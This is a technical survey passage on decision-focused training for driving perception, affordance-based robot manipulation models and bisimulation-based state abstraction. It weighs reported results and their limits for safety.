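Decision-focused training improves decisions mainly when the model class, the set of relationships that a type of model can learn, does not include the true relationship. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example in which a driver chooses between two roads whose travel times follow curves, but the model can learn only straight lines. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road in some conditions. Lines trained on the decision loss are far from the data, but they cross in the right place and lead to no wrong choices on the training examples.

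When the model class does contain the truth, ordinary training often learns faster than decision-focused training. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) analyzes how quickly regret, the average amount by which decisions are worse than the best ones, falls as the number of examples, *n*, grows. If near-ties between the best action and the next best can be arbitrarily common, both methods have a guaranteed rate of about 1/√*n*. In a particular problem, near-ties are usually limited. If the chance of a gap smaller than *δ* is at most proportional to *δ*, regret falls roughly as 1/*n* for ordinary training and as 1/*n*^(2/3) for decision-focused training. Reducing regret to a tenth then takes about 10 times as much data with ordinary training and 32 times as much with decision-focused training.

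Hu and colleagues illustrate the reason with a problem in which the model only has to learn where the best action changes. The candidate points between two neighbouring examples all lead to the same decisions on the training data, so they have the same decision loss. Ordinary regression can still separate them because it uses the size of every cost. In simulations, the measured exponents were −1.02 for ordinary training and −0.67 for training on decisions, close to the predicted −1 and −2/3.

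The faster rates depend on several assumptions. The examples must be independent, the set of available actions must be known, and the planner's objective must be a weighted sum of the unknown quantities. Exact ties must almost never occur, and a model that is accurate on average must also be accurate in nearly every individual case.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reached a similar conclusion for smooth, nonlinear objectives. If the model class contains the truth and there is enough data, ordinary training is at least as likely as decision-focused training to keep regret, the shortfall from the best possible decision, within any given level. Regret shrinks as 1/*n* under both methods, where *n* is the number of training examples, so they differ by a constant factor. If the model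 class does not contain the truth, the order reverses.

Hu and colleagues also compared ordinary training with SPO+, a decision-focused method, on a simulated route-finding problem with 40 road segments. The true relationship between the inputs and travel times was curved. When the models were restricted to straight lines, SPO+ did better, though its decisions could still be poor. Ordinary training did better with the correct type of curve or with a flexible model that could only approximate it. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's earlier tests on a similar grid, least squares and SPO+ performed about equally when the true relationship was nearly straight, and SPO+ did better as the relationship became more curved. But with 5,000 examples, a flexible method trained in the ordinary way did about as well as SPO+.

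SPO+ is not guaranteed to find the best available model when the model class does not include the true model, which is the case where decision-focused training can help most. In Gupta and Huang's simulations of this case, SPO+ led to worse decisions than the best model in the class, while their own surrogate loss kept improving with more data. In a 2026 tutorial, Liu agrees about when each method works best and adds that statistical guarantees exist for only a small share of the decisions people want to automate.

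The theory applies only partly to driving. A car that chooses between braking, slowing and driving on could use a model that predicts a single loss for each action. Choosing a path is harder, because the positions of other road users determine which paths are safe. If a pedestrian is equally likely to be one metre to the left or right, the average position is in the middle, and a planner that avoids only that point may hit the pedestrian. Liu explains that such problems can require the probabilities of all the possibilities, and that no single forecast is enough for some of them. Most of the theory also covers only a single decision, but a car makes a long series of them.

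The decision loss can also guide which examples people label. If each travel-time forecast could be wrong by up to 0.3 minutes, more data cannot change the choice between forecasts of 15 and 16 minutes, but it could change the choice between 10.6 and 10.4. Liu recommends collecting labels in cases like the second pair. This depends on accurate error margins, since people would not collect new labels where the model is confidently wrong.

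### From planners to object detectors

Running a full driving planner for every training image is slow, and many planners provide no gradient. Perception researchers have therefore mostly kept ordinary losses and given more weight to errors that seem likely to affect the car's actions.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister et al., 2022) describes how to train a system that predicts the paths of other road users according to how its errors affect the car's control. One version measures how much the car's planned control changes when a road user's true path replaces the predicted one, and gives that road user more weight in training when the change is large. This requires running the planner but not calculating its gradient. The method improved driving in a simulator.

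In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko and colleagues (2024) weighted each pedestrian by distance and by how soon a collision could occur in the worst case. Unlike a class weight, this weight differs from one pedestrian to the next. Their detectors missed fewer of the pedestrians at greatest risk, without doing worse on the others.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, concentrate on where a detector places an object. Detectors commonly learn from the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measure treats a box that is one metre too far away the same as one that is a metre too close, although a planner that receives the first may brake too late. Their version, EC-IoU, gives each point in the true box a weight of

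(distance from the car to the centre of the box / distance from the car to the point)^*α*

In a one-dimensional example, a lorry occupies the stretch from 8 to 12 metres ahead. Predictions of 7 to 11 metres and 9 to 13 metres both have an ordinary overlap of 0.6. With *α* = 2, EC-IoU gives the nearer prediction 0.66 and the farther one 0.54. A perfect prediction still scores 1, so the loss does not reward a detector for placing everything too close.

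Liao and colleagues tested EC-IoU on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They trained two camera-based detectors in the usual way, continued training with either the original loss or EC-IoU, and averaged three runs of each. EC-IoU slightly improved ordinary accuracy as well as the safety measures. For one detector, PETR, the standard nuScenes detection score rose from 52.07 to 52.52 with *α* = 4.

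They then added EC-IoU to SparseDrive, a network that learns detection, prediction and planning together, and left its other losses unchanged. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Detection loss | Standard detection score | EC-IoU | Collision rate of planned paths | Distance from human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 42.46% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, *α* = 2 | 51.68 | 43.15% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
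| With EC-IoU, *α* = 4 | 51.46 | 43.25% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

With *α* = 4, the collision rate fell by 30%, while the standard detection score fell by about one point. Among these networks, the one with the highest detection score had the most collisions.

The evidence is promising but limited. Collisions were rare under every loss, so a small number of cases could account for much of the difference, and the reported averages do not show how much the runs varied. The drives were recordings, so other road users could not react to the planned path. Some of the improvement might have come from adding any overlap term, since the original SparseDrive loss had none and Liao and colleagues did not test an ordinary one. But the further fall in collisions from *α* = 2 to *α* = 4 suggests that the extra weight on the near side helped.

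EC-IoU also revealed a weakness in detectors that combine a car's own lidar with roadside lidar. The combined system scored 67.5 when judged by ordinary overlap from the car's viewpoint, compared with 57.0 for the car's lidar alone. With EC-IoU, the scores were 55.8 and 55.1. The roadside data helped the system find objects, but the system tended to place them slightly too far from the car. Liao and colleagues suggest that training with EC-IoU could correct this, but they have not yet tested it.

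### When the planner changes

A model trained through one planner may learn only what that planner needs. Suppose a third road opens, which takes 12 minutes, and both models forecast its time correctly. The model that forecasts 15 and 16 minutes for the old roads had no decision loss before, but it now sends the driver down the new road and wastes two minutes. The model that forecasts 10.6 and 10.4 still wastes only one.

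Adding an action to a car's planner has the same effect. If the car can only brake or drive on, it should brake whether the probability of a child is 0.5% or 50%, so decision-focused training doesn't teach the network to distinguish the two cases. If engineers later allow the car to slow to walking pace, it should slow at 0.5% and brake at 50%. A network that outputs 50% in both cases would make the car brake when it only needed to slow. Ordinary training avoids this problem if its probabilities are accurate, and Hu and colleagues cite as an advantage that people can use ordinary predictions to examine what would happen under different constraints.

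A planner's blind spots are more dangerous because the decision loss does not reveal them. If the planner's costs leave out cyclists approaching from behind, failing to detect one adds nothing to the loss, even if the car then turns into the cyclist's path. The loss also misses hazards that the planner would handle badly even with perfect information, because better perception would not change its action. Designers can reduce this risk by computing the training costs from actual outcomes, such as collisions in a simulator, instead of from the planner's estimates.

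EC-IoU does not depend on a particular planner, but it gives more weight to the near side of every object, whether or not the object is in the car's way. The near side of a parked car gets extra weight even if the road ahead is clear. Liao and colleagues propose adding the time to collision, the shape of the road and the intentions of other road users. They trained and tested SparseDrive with its own planner, so their results do not show whether the improved perception would also help a different planner.

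Retraining may be manageable, since each SparseDrive run took about four hours on four graphics processors, but engineers would also have to repeat their safety tests. A mixed loss could reduce the need for retraining. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the decision loss with ordinary squared error, and SparseDrive similarly has separate losses for detection, prediction and planning. If the loss for the two roads is the decision loss plus 0.01 times the mean squared error, the forecast of 15 and 16 scores 0.25 and the forecast of 10.6 and 10.4 scores 1.004. A forecast of 10.2 and 10.8 scores only 0.0004 and would still lead to the right choice after the third road opened.

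## Affordances, or perceiving what can be done

An alternative to training perception through a planner is to choose outputs that describe possible actions, such as whether a car has room to change lanes or where a robot could take hold of a pan. Psychologists call these possibilities affordances.

### Gibson's theory

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, Gibson asked how an animal gets from seeing surfaces to seeing what it can do with them. He proposed that this takes no extra step, because the composition and layout of a surface may determine what it affords. An animal that sees firm, level ground would then also see that it can walk there. Gibson called this hypothesis radical because it implies that animals perceive the value and meaning of things directly.

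An affordance depends on both the animal and the object. A seat at knee height for an adult affords sitting to the adult, but it is too high for a small child. Affordances are still facts about the world. *To see things is to perceive what they afford*, an article on Gibson's concept, stresses that they are not part of anyone's experience, so a chair affords sitting even when nobody is looking at it.

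Gibson also claimed that perceiving an affordance does not require classifying the object. A person does not have to name a stone to see that it would fit in the hand and could be thrown. The same stone could also be a paperweight or a hammer, so no single category covers all its uses. Gibson did not deny that people classify things, but his theory does not explain how.

For Gibson, an affordance is what a thing offers an animal "for good or ill", so the edge of a cliff affords falling. But the engineers who turned affordances into training targets have mostly used the beneficial ones.

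### A few measurements for driving

*DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) proposed affordances as a compromise between two designs for driverless cars. One analysed the whole scene before choosing an action, while the other converted an image straight into a driving command. The *DeepDriving* network takes a camera image and outputs 13 numbers, including the car's angle to the road and its distances from the lane markings and the cars ahead. A simple controller uses these numbers to steer and set the speed. For example, if the car is half a metre to the right of the lane's centre, the controller steers left.

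The researchers trained the network on 12 hours of human driving in a video game, where software could record the true value of each number. The system then drove well in a wide range of virtual environments. A separate version learned to estimate the distance to other cars in real photographs.

A short list of numbers is easy to check, but it can describe only the hazards its designers included. None of the 13 numbers describes a pedestrian. If a child steps into an otherwise empty lane, the correct outputs are the same as for a clear road, so even with a perfect network, the controller would not brake for the child.

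*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) extended the idea to city streets. Its network takes in camera images and a direction from the navigation system, such as "turn left". It outputs six values, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, whether a traffic light is red and whether the car must make an emergency stop. The network needs the direction because the car's correct position at a junction depends on where it is going. The network learned from labelled images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In simulated tests, the system completed more journeys and had fewer accidents than earlier systems. The network can signal an emergency stop for a pedestrian without classifying the obstacle as a pedestrian, but someone still has to decide which training images call for a stop.

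*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) used similar quantities to train a controller by trial and error. In one version, the simulator supplied the exact values, so tests of that version could not show whether a camera system would estimate them well enough. The paper's ultimate goal was to remove the hand-chosen list of quantities, for example by letting the system learn a representation from rewards.

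### Maps of where to grasp or push

Robots that handle objects usually represent affordances as a map over the camera image. Each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 for how suitable that spot is for an action, with separate maps for grasping and pushing. A robot can produce its own training labels by trying a grasp and recording whether it worked, so nobody has to name the objects. With cross-entropy training, each value in the grasping map approximates the chance that a grasp there will succeed.

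*Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) credits Transporter Networks with establishing this approach. The system takes an image and outputs one map of where to pick something up and another of where to put it down. It learned these maps from demonstrations, without an explicit model of each object.

*RAAP* (Zhuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts both a contact point and a direction of movement, because a map of contact points does not specify how to move after contact. When the robot has to open an unfamiliar cabinet, the system searches a collection of recorded actions for similar ones, such as opening a microwave. It transfers the contact point from the closest match but combines several matches to predict the direction, because a single example is often misleading. It does not predict force, so on the real robot a separate controller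 regulates how hard the arm pushes.

Song and colleagues warn that a predicted affordance may not be feasible. A map can mark a handle that the arm cannot reach, so the robot still needs a planner to check the movement.

### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Language models can suggest useful steps for a task, but they may suggest steps that a particular robot cannot carry out. SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, addresses this by combining two estimates for each skill in the robot's repertoire:

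score = probability that the skill is a useful next step × probability that the skill will succeed

A language model uses the instruction and the steps taken so far to estimate how useful each skill would be. A separate network estimates each skill's chance of success from the robot's current view. This network learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the expected reward could represent the chance of success. The robot performs the skill with the highest combined score, and the system then rescores the skills for the next step.

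Suppose someone asks a robot to warm some soup, which is in a metal bowl. The figures below are illustrative.

| Skill | Useful next step | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the hob | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pour the soup into a ceramic bowl | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The language model's estimates alone would favor the hob, but this robot can rarely turn the knob. Multiplying those estimates by the estimated chances of success gives the microwave the highest score, even though metal can spark in a microwave. The success estimate is high because the robot is good at putting bowls in microwaves, and the language model's estimate doesn't account for the bowl being metal because the image isn't part of its input.

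An expected-loss calculation gives a different answer. Suppose that failing at a step counts as a loss of 1, and that a metal bowl in the microwave has a one-in-five chance of causing damage that counts as a loss of 50. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9.1 for using the microwave and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for pouring the soup into a ceramic bowl.

### Where the training maps come from

Labelling every useful spot on thousands of objects by hand would be expensive, so Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UAD*, used existing AI models to produce the labels. An image network divided computer models of 206 household objects into regions. GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, then suggested tasks for each object and chose a region for each task. For a coffee mug, it might choose the rim for drinking and pouring. Finally, software scored each point on the object by how closely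 it resembled the chosen region.

Tang and colleagues used these scores to train a network that takes in an image and an instruction and outputs an affordance map. A second network learned to control a robot using the maps and depth measurements, from only ten demonstrations per task. The robot succeeded in 73% of trials across three real-world tasks, with ten trials per task. The real-world test did not compare this system with any others. In simulation, the robot generally did better with these maps than with ordinary images or other pretrained representations.

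Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *VLAff*, took their labels from first-person videos. Software recorded where people's fingertips touched an object, the shape of the hand and its path afterwards. The dataset has about 204,000 episodes. The trained model takes an image and an instruction and outputs a map of contact points, a hand pose and a path. Further software converts these outputs into robot movements.

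Without any training on the test tasks, the system succeeded in 34 of 50 trials in real kitchens, compared with 26 of 50 for an earlier system, VidBot. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance. In simulation, VidBot did slightly better, at 85% compared with 83%.

Oh and colleagues also tested what each prediction contributed when a real robot learned to open a fridge by trial and error. Without the map of contact points, the robot never succeeded. Removing the hand pose mattered much less, which the researchers attribute to the difference between a human hand and the robot's gripper. This fits Gibson's point that an affordance depends on who is acting. Human videos show what people can do, but a robot may be unable to do the same thing safely or at all.

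### Adding affordances to vision-language-action models

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text. It can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. A vision-language-action model also outputs a robot's next short sequence of movements, based on camera images, an instruction and usually the current position of the robot's arm. Developers train this model on recordings of robots performing tasks.

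Such a model can recognise an object and still act on the wrong part of it. Kong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AffordVLA*, give the example of a robot that identifies a skillet but grasps its body instead of its handle. They use a separate network, called a teacher, to produce image features that emphasise the part needed for the task. During training, the robot's model learns to produce similar features. Its loss is

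loss = action loss − 0.5 × similarity

where the action loss measures how far the predicted movements are from the demonstration, and similarity is the average cosine similarity between the two sets of features. Higher similarity lowers the loss. The robot no longer needs the teacher after training.

Kong and colleagues tested AffordVLA on five simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 trials per task in each setting. It succeeded 61.2% of the time in ordinary scenes and 28.8% in scenes with clutter and changed lighting. The best averages among the comparison systems were 46.4% and 10.2%. But AffordVLA started from a newer pretrained model, π0.5, which was not among the comparison systems in this test, so a direct comparison with and without the teacher is more informative. With the teacher, AffordVLA needed about 5,200 fewer training steps to reach an average success rate of 45%.

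The teacher's map could instead go straight into the robot's model as an extra input. On most of eight real tasks, this version did worse than the unmodified π0.5. It also increased the delay before each new set of movements from 80 to 207 milliseconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel about 10 centimetres during the delay instead of 4, which matters if a person reaches into its path.

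*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier model, π0, to predict which object to use, where to touch it, and its three-dimensional shape and position. The part of the network that controls the arm receives these predictions along with features of the image and instruction. The researchers first trained the affordance part on 8.8 million examples of locating objects and contact points. They then trained the whole model on robot recordings with automatically generated affordance labels, and finally on the target tasks.

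They compared several versions on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN. The CALVIN score is the average number of consecutive instructions, out of five, that the robot completed in an unfamiliar environment.

| Version | LIBERO success rate | CALVIN score |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0 | 94.4% | 3.84 |
| Extra robot recordings, no affordances | 92.4% | 3.93 |
| Affordance part frozen after its first stage of training | 67.1% | 2.83 |
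| Full system | 95.8% | 4.33 |

The extra recordings alone cannot explain the gain on CALVIN. Affordance predictions can also make a robot perform much worse if they do not adapt to the task and the robot, as happened with the frozen version.

In tests on a real robot, with 15 trials per task, the average success rate on eight simple tasks rose from 70.8% for π0 to 88.3% with affordances. For starting a toaster, successes rose from 4 to 13. The original π0 could usually reach the right part of the toaster but often closed its gripper instead of pressing the button. The researchers did not test the version with extra recordings but no affordances on the real robot, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra recordings.

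Affordances may also matter less than the underlying model. On a test with changed cameras, lighting, layouts and instructions, Yu and colleagues' system succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 45.5% for π0. But π0.5, without their affordance component, reached 84.2%.

### Learning from people without copying their movements

*AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that affordances help. Its model takes in recent camera images, an instruction and the robot's current position. It predicts the next video frames, maps of the relevant object and contact area in those frames, and the robot's movements. Robot recordings train all of these predictions, while human videos, which contain no robot movements, can still train the visual ones.

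The researchers trained the model with and without affordance maps, and with and without human video (more than 300 hours of it). They tested each combination on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of 24 kitchen tasks. Each figure below is the average success rate over three training runs, with 1,200 trials per run.

| | Robot recordings only | Robot recordings and human video |
|---|---|---|
| Without affordances | 57.3% | 55.1% |
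| With affordances | 63.7% | 69.4% |

Human video slightly reduced the success rate without affordances and raised it by 5.7 percentage points with them. The standard deviation between training runs was only about half a point. The pattern was the same on CALVIN. You et al. argue that human videos contain many changes that do not matter to a robot, such as the appearance of people's hands, and that the affordance maps show the model which changes are relevant.

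The comparison does not show whether information about actions is necessary, because the version without affordances also had fewer labels to learn from. Outlines of the relevant objects might have helped just as much. Yu and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that extra labels alone are not enough. When they kept all the affordance labels but prevented the three predictions from sharing information, the success rate on LIBERO fell from 95.8% to 90.3%. But that experiment did not test plain object outlines either.

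You and colleagues also compared their system with another video-based model, Cosmos Policy, on a real robot. Both had 50 demonstrations per task. Across five simple tasks, their system succeeded in 56 of 75 trials and Cosmos Policy in 32. The improvement is large, but the two systems differ in more than their use of affordances.

### Categories behind the maps

Most of these systems still use categories alongside affordances. The teacher in AffordVLA turns an instruction into the names of parts, such as "hammer handle", and then finds those parts in the image. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of each object when they asked it to suggest tasks. Yu and colleagues' labelling software assigns a category to the target object in each selected frame. You and colleagues built their maps from existing object and interaction labels.

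VLAff relies less on names, because its contact maps come from where people's fingers touched things, but its software still uses a vision-language model to identify the object and the action in each video. In driving, an output such as "the nearest traffic light is red" combines a category with an affordance.

When labelling software misidentifies an object, it can also get the object's affordances wrong. For example, if it mistakes a soldering iron for a pen, it may mark the hot metal tip as the place to grasp, because people hold pens near the tip. If the labels serve only to train the robot's internal features, the finished system may have no explicit label for an engineer to check.

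The practical difference between affordance maps and part names can also be small. On images from real robot scenes, Tang and colleagues compared their maps with those of OpenSeeD, a model that outlines whatever object or part a user names. Their model scored 0.840 and OpenSeeD 0.836 on area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates the correct pixels from the rest (0.5 is chance). The affordance model did have the advantage of giving each pixel a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

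An object's category can also carry information about danger that a grasp map omits. If a bottle of bleach and a bottle of milk have the same shape, a robot can grasp and pour them in the same way. It may not need to tell them apart to put them on a shelf, but it does to fill a child's glass.

### Why a possible action may not be safe

The studies of UAD, VLAff, AffordVLA, AffordanceVLA and AffordanceWAM measured how often robots completed tasks and how well maps matched people's labels, along with details such as speed and wasted grasps. They did not measure harm or report how often a robot hit a person, broke something or used too much force. The 2018 driving study counted accidents, but only in simulation, and its system differed from the earlier ones in several ways.

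A higher success rate can make a robot safer, since it will break fewer cups, but the success rate counts all failures equally. Suppose a robot can pick up a wine glass by the rim or by the stem. Grasping the rim succeeds 95% of the time, but a failure breaks the glass. Grasping the stem succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure means only that the gripper closes on air. If a broken glass counts as 100 units of harm and a missed grasp as 1, the expected harm is 5 for the rim and 0.1 for the stem, yet the rim would score higher on a map of the chance of success.

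Some harmful actions count as successes. A system built by You and colleagues raised the success rate for closing a drawer from 7 of 15 trials to 12 of 15. If the test records only whether the drawer closes, a robot that closes it on a child's fingers has succeeded. A more capable robot might then be more dangerous, because it would push the drawer shut more reliably. Benchmarks of household hazards can test for such cases.

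The training losses, like ordinary cross-entropy, also give no extra weight to dangerous errors. Wrongly marking a hot pan as a good place to hold can therefore produce the same loss as wrongly marking the cool end of a spoon. Engineers could add that weight, but they would first need labels showing which places are dangerous.

Another option is to predict the chance of harm separately and combine it with the chance of success when choosing an action. Training a model to predict harm is harder than training a grasp map, because a robot can safely try thousands of grasps on plastic blocks but must not burn people or crush their fingers to collect data. Engineers would need simulated accidents, records of real ones or people's judgements, each of which can miss a hazard.

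VLAff's one safeguard is to generate several paths for the arm and choose among them partly by checking whether they pass through occupied space. Oh and colleagues do not report how many collisions this prevents, and acknowledge that the system sometimes proposes physically implausible paths. The check also uses only the positions of things, so brushing against a curtain and striking a person's face could count as equal collisions, although a robot may need to push the curtain aside to do its job. To treat them differently, the robot has to identify what is in the way, or at least estimate how much harm touching it would do.

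## Discarding detail that the task does not need

A robot arm must treat a curtain and a face differently, but it can usually ignore the curtain's colour. A system that treats red and blue curtains as one situation can apply what it learns about one to the other. Merging situations in this way is called state abstraction, and it is harmless as long as the merged situations are the same in every way that matters to the task. Researchers define "the same" in several ways.

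### Three tests for merging situations

The definitions start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. In each state, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. Penalties count as negative rewards. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five definitions from strictest to loosest, and three are enough to show the pattern.

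The strictest rule for merging states is bisimulation, which merges two states if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. A looser rule requires only that each action has the same value in both states, meaning the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The loosest requires only that both states have the same best action.

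Suppose a car may meet any of five things in its lane, and braking carries a penalty of 1 for each of them. Driving over a white or grey bag carries no penalty. Driving over a rock bursts a tyre at once, for a penalty of 50. Driving over nails causes a slow puncture, which brings the same penalty some minutes later. Hitting a child carries a penalty of 1,000.

| What must match | Groups | Detail discarded |
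|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | Both bags; rock; nails; child | Colour of the bag |
| Value of every action | Both bags; rock and nails; child | How and when the damage happens |
| Best action | Both bags; rock, nails and child | How bad a collision would be |

The last grouping works only if the car is sure which group an object belongs to. If an object has a 0.5% chance of being a rock and is otherwise a bag, driving on has an expected loss of 0.25 and the car should not brake. If the 0.5% chance is of a child instead, the expected loss is 5 and the car should brake. The planner cannot choose correctly if the perception system reports only a 0.5% chance of "something to brake for".

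### A distance between situations

Bisimulation is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in reward keeps two states apart as firmly as a huge one. Researchers therefore turned it into a distance. For states *i* and *j*,

*d*(*i*, *j*) = |*r*i − *r*j| + *γ* *W*(*P*i, *P*j)

The first term is the gap between the immediate rewards. In the second term, *P*i and *P*j are the probabilities of the possible next states, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance between them, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The distance between any two next states is again *d*, so *d* also includes differences in later rewards. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight.

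For example, a car might have a choice of two gaps in traffic with the same immediate reward. Entering the first leads to a collision 10% of the time, and entering the second 30% of the time. If a collision and a clear road are 1,000 apart, *W* is 20% of that distance, or 200. With *γ* = 0.9, the two situations are 180 apart. The colour of the other cars affects neither the reward term nor *W*.

The original bisimulation metric compares two states under every action and takes the largest result, which is hard to compute from images. Most learning methods compare states only under the agent's current behaviour, which can hide differences. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this approach for averaging rewards. For example, if a car in training brakes half the time, a situation where the reward is −1 for braking and 0 for driving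 on has the same average reward as one where these values are reversed, although the best actions are opposite. The paper instead measures distances between state-action pairs.

### Training on the distance

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained a network to convert images into lists of numbers whose distances follow this formula. Each training step takes two moments from the agent's experience, with lists *z*i and *z*j, and reduces

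loss = (‖*z*i − *z*j‖ − |*r*i − *r*j| − *γ* *W*(*P*i, *P*j))²

where ‖*z*i − *z*j‖ is the distance between the lists and a second network predicts *P*i and *P*j. If two images differ only in their backgrounds, their rewards and predicted futures match, so training brings their lists together. SIRL, the method that asks people which robot movements are alike, has a similar aim, but here the similarity comes from rewards and needs no human answers.

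Zhang and colleagues tested the bisimulation method on simulated robots that had to walk, run or spin an object. It did substantially better than the other methods when natural videos played behind the robot, although a method that learned by reconstructing the image generally did best with plain backgrounds. The bisimulation method also worked on natural videos after training with only moving coloured circles in the background.

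They then tried a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles. The table shows averages over 100 drives.

| Method | Distance driven | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|
| No separate loss for the representation (SAC) | 123 m | 4,604 |
| Predicting rewards and the next representation (DeepMDP) | 107 m | 1,958 |
| Bisimulation distance | 179 m | 2,673 |

The bisimulation method drove farthest but crashed harder than DeepMDP. The reward, which was the same for all three methods, penalised crashes lightly, subtracting the equivalent of one metre of progress for every 10,000 newton-seconds of impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a wall at 36 kilometres per hour and stops, the impact is 15,000 newton-seconds, so the direct penalty equals 1.5 metres of progress. The car also loses any progress it would have made afterwards, but a bisimulation distance based on this reward still gives little weight to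 how violent a crash is.

### Later tests

Later results support the idea of discarding irrelevant detail more than they support this way of training a system to do it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five distance-based methods with SAC and DeepMDP on 370 combinations of task and noise. Zhang and colleagues' method consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. The greyscale videos that many earlier studies had used as distractions were hardly more difficult than plain backgrounds.

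Luo and colleagues also measured how well each network filtered out noise. Let *S* be the average distance between representations of the same situation with different noise, and *R* the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. Their score is (*R* − *S*)/(*R* + *S*), so a network that ignores noise completely scores 1. Networks trained only on the distance loss filtered out some noise, but less than networks trained to predict their own next representation. Adding the distance loss to that prediction loss generally did not improve filtering. One possible reason is that the theory defines the distance for the agent's current behaviour, while the training data include rewards from its earlier behaviour.

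*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle without the distance. It trains a representation to predict rewards and its own next value. A second network predicts the same next value from the full history of images and actions. If the second network does better, the representation has lost useful information, and training changes it to close the gap. A representation that kept everything would also pass this test, so the method removes distractions by limiting how much information the representation can hold.

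On six tasks with video backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera, their system averaged 701 points and Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 68. The same system trained to reconstruct images averaged 417, which is good evidence that the training objective matters. In a separate test, a simulated robot arm worked in front of 88 different indoor scenes. The researchers took an image from a cube-lifting task and found the images with the most similar representations. Of these, 8% came from the same scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, a well-known system that reconstructs images. The two systems performed about equally well on the arm's tasks, although DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters.

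Rare hazards make the bisimulation distance hard to learn. If every reward in the training data is zero, a network can reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same representation. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes this collapse in tasks with sparse rewards and replaces the observed rewards with predicted ones. Similarly, if a car is penalized only for collisions and has never had one, its training data contain no reward that distinguishes a dangerous gap in traffic from a safe one.

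### Models that predict only what affects value

The same reasoning applies to an agent's model of what will happen next. Planning software often rates an action by adding its immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same result in this calculation for a chosen set of policies (ways of acting) and value functions. If the wind is equally likely to blow a bag to the left or the right, and both outcomes have the same value for the car, a model that always predicts "left" is value equivalent to an accurate one. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies the success of MuZero, a game-playing system. They also show that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify,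 until only an accurate model remains.

### When the goal changes

Suppose a car's cost function counts only delay and human injury. Braking for a dog or a bag has a cost of 1, and driving into either has a cost of 0. Dogs and bags move differently, but if neither can add to the cost wherever it goes, even bisimulation, the strictest of the three tests, merges them.

Later, the designers correct the costs so that hitting a dog costs 100. If one in 200 of the merged objects is a dog, driving on has an expected cost of 0.5, so the planner drives on and hits every dog. A car that could tell dogs from the other objects would brake only for dogs, at an average cost of 0.005. No calculation on the representation can tell them apart, because the planner receives the same numbers for both. Engineers would have to retrain the perception system on sensor data, if they had kept suitable recordings.

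A classifier with a "dog" label would need only a new entry in the cost matrix, but one that labels dogs "other object" would have the same problem as the merged representation. Using categories therefore prevents the problem only if someone has chosen the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues' driving network placed views with an obstacle on the right close together, whether the obstacle was a wall, a car or a lorry. That grouping is sensible for a car rewarded for covering distance. If the planner were later penalised for injuries to people in other vehicles as well, it would need to tell a car from a wall.

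Zhang and colleagues argue that a representation should still work after the reward changes if the new reward depends only on causes of the old one. In their tests, a representation learned for walking also worked for standing and running, but they would not expect it to work for picking up objects. By the same reasoning, a car's representation should still be usable if designers make the penalty for injuring a person ten times as large, but not if they add a penalty for injuring dogs. Freed and colleagues say that their representation must be relearned when the reward changes. They point out that models such as DreamerV4 avoid this by learning from video without a particular task, but this takes far more data and a much larger model.

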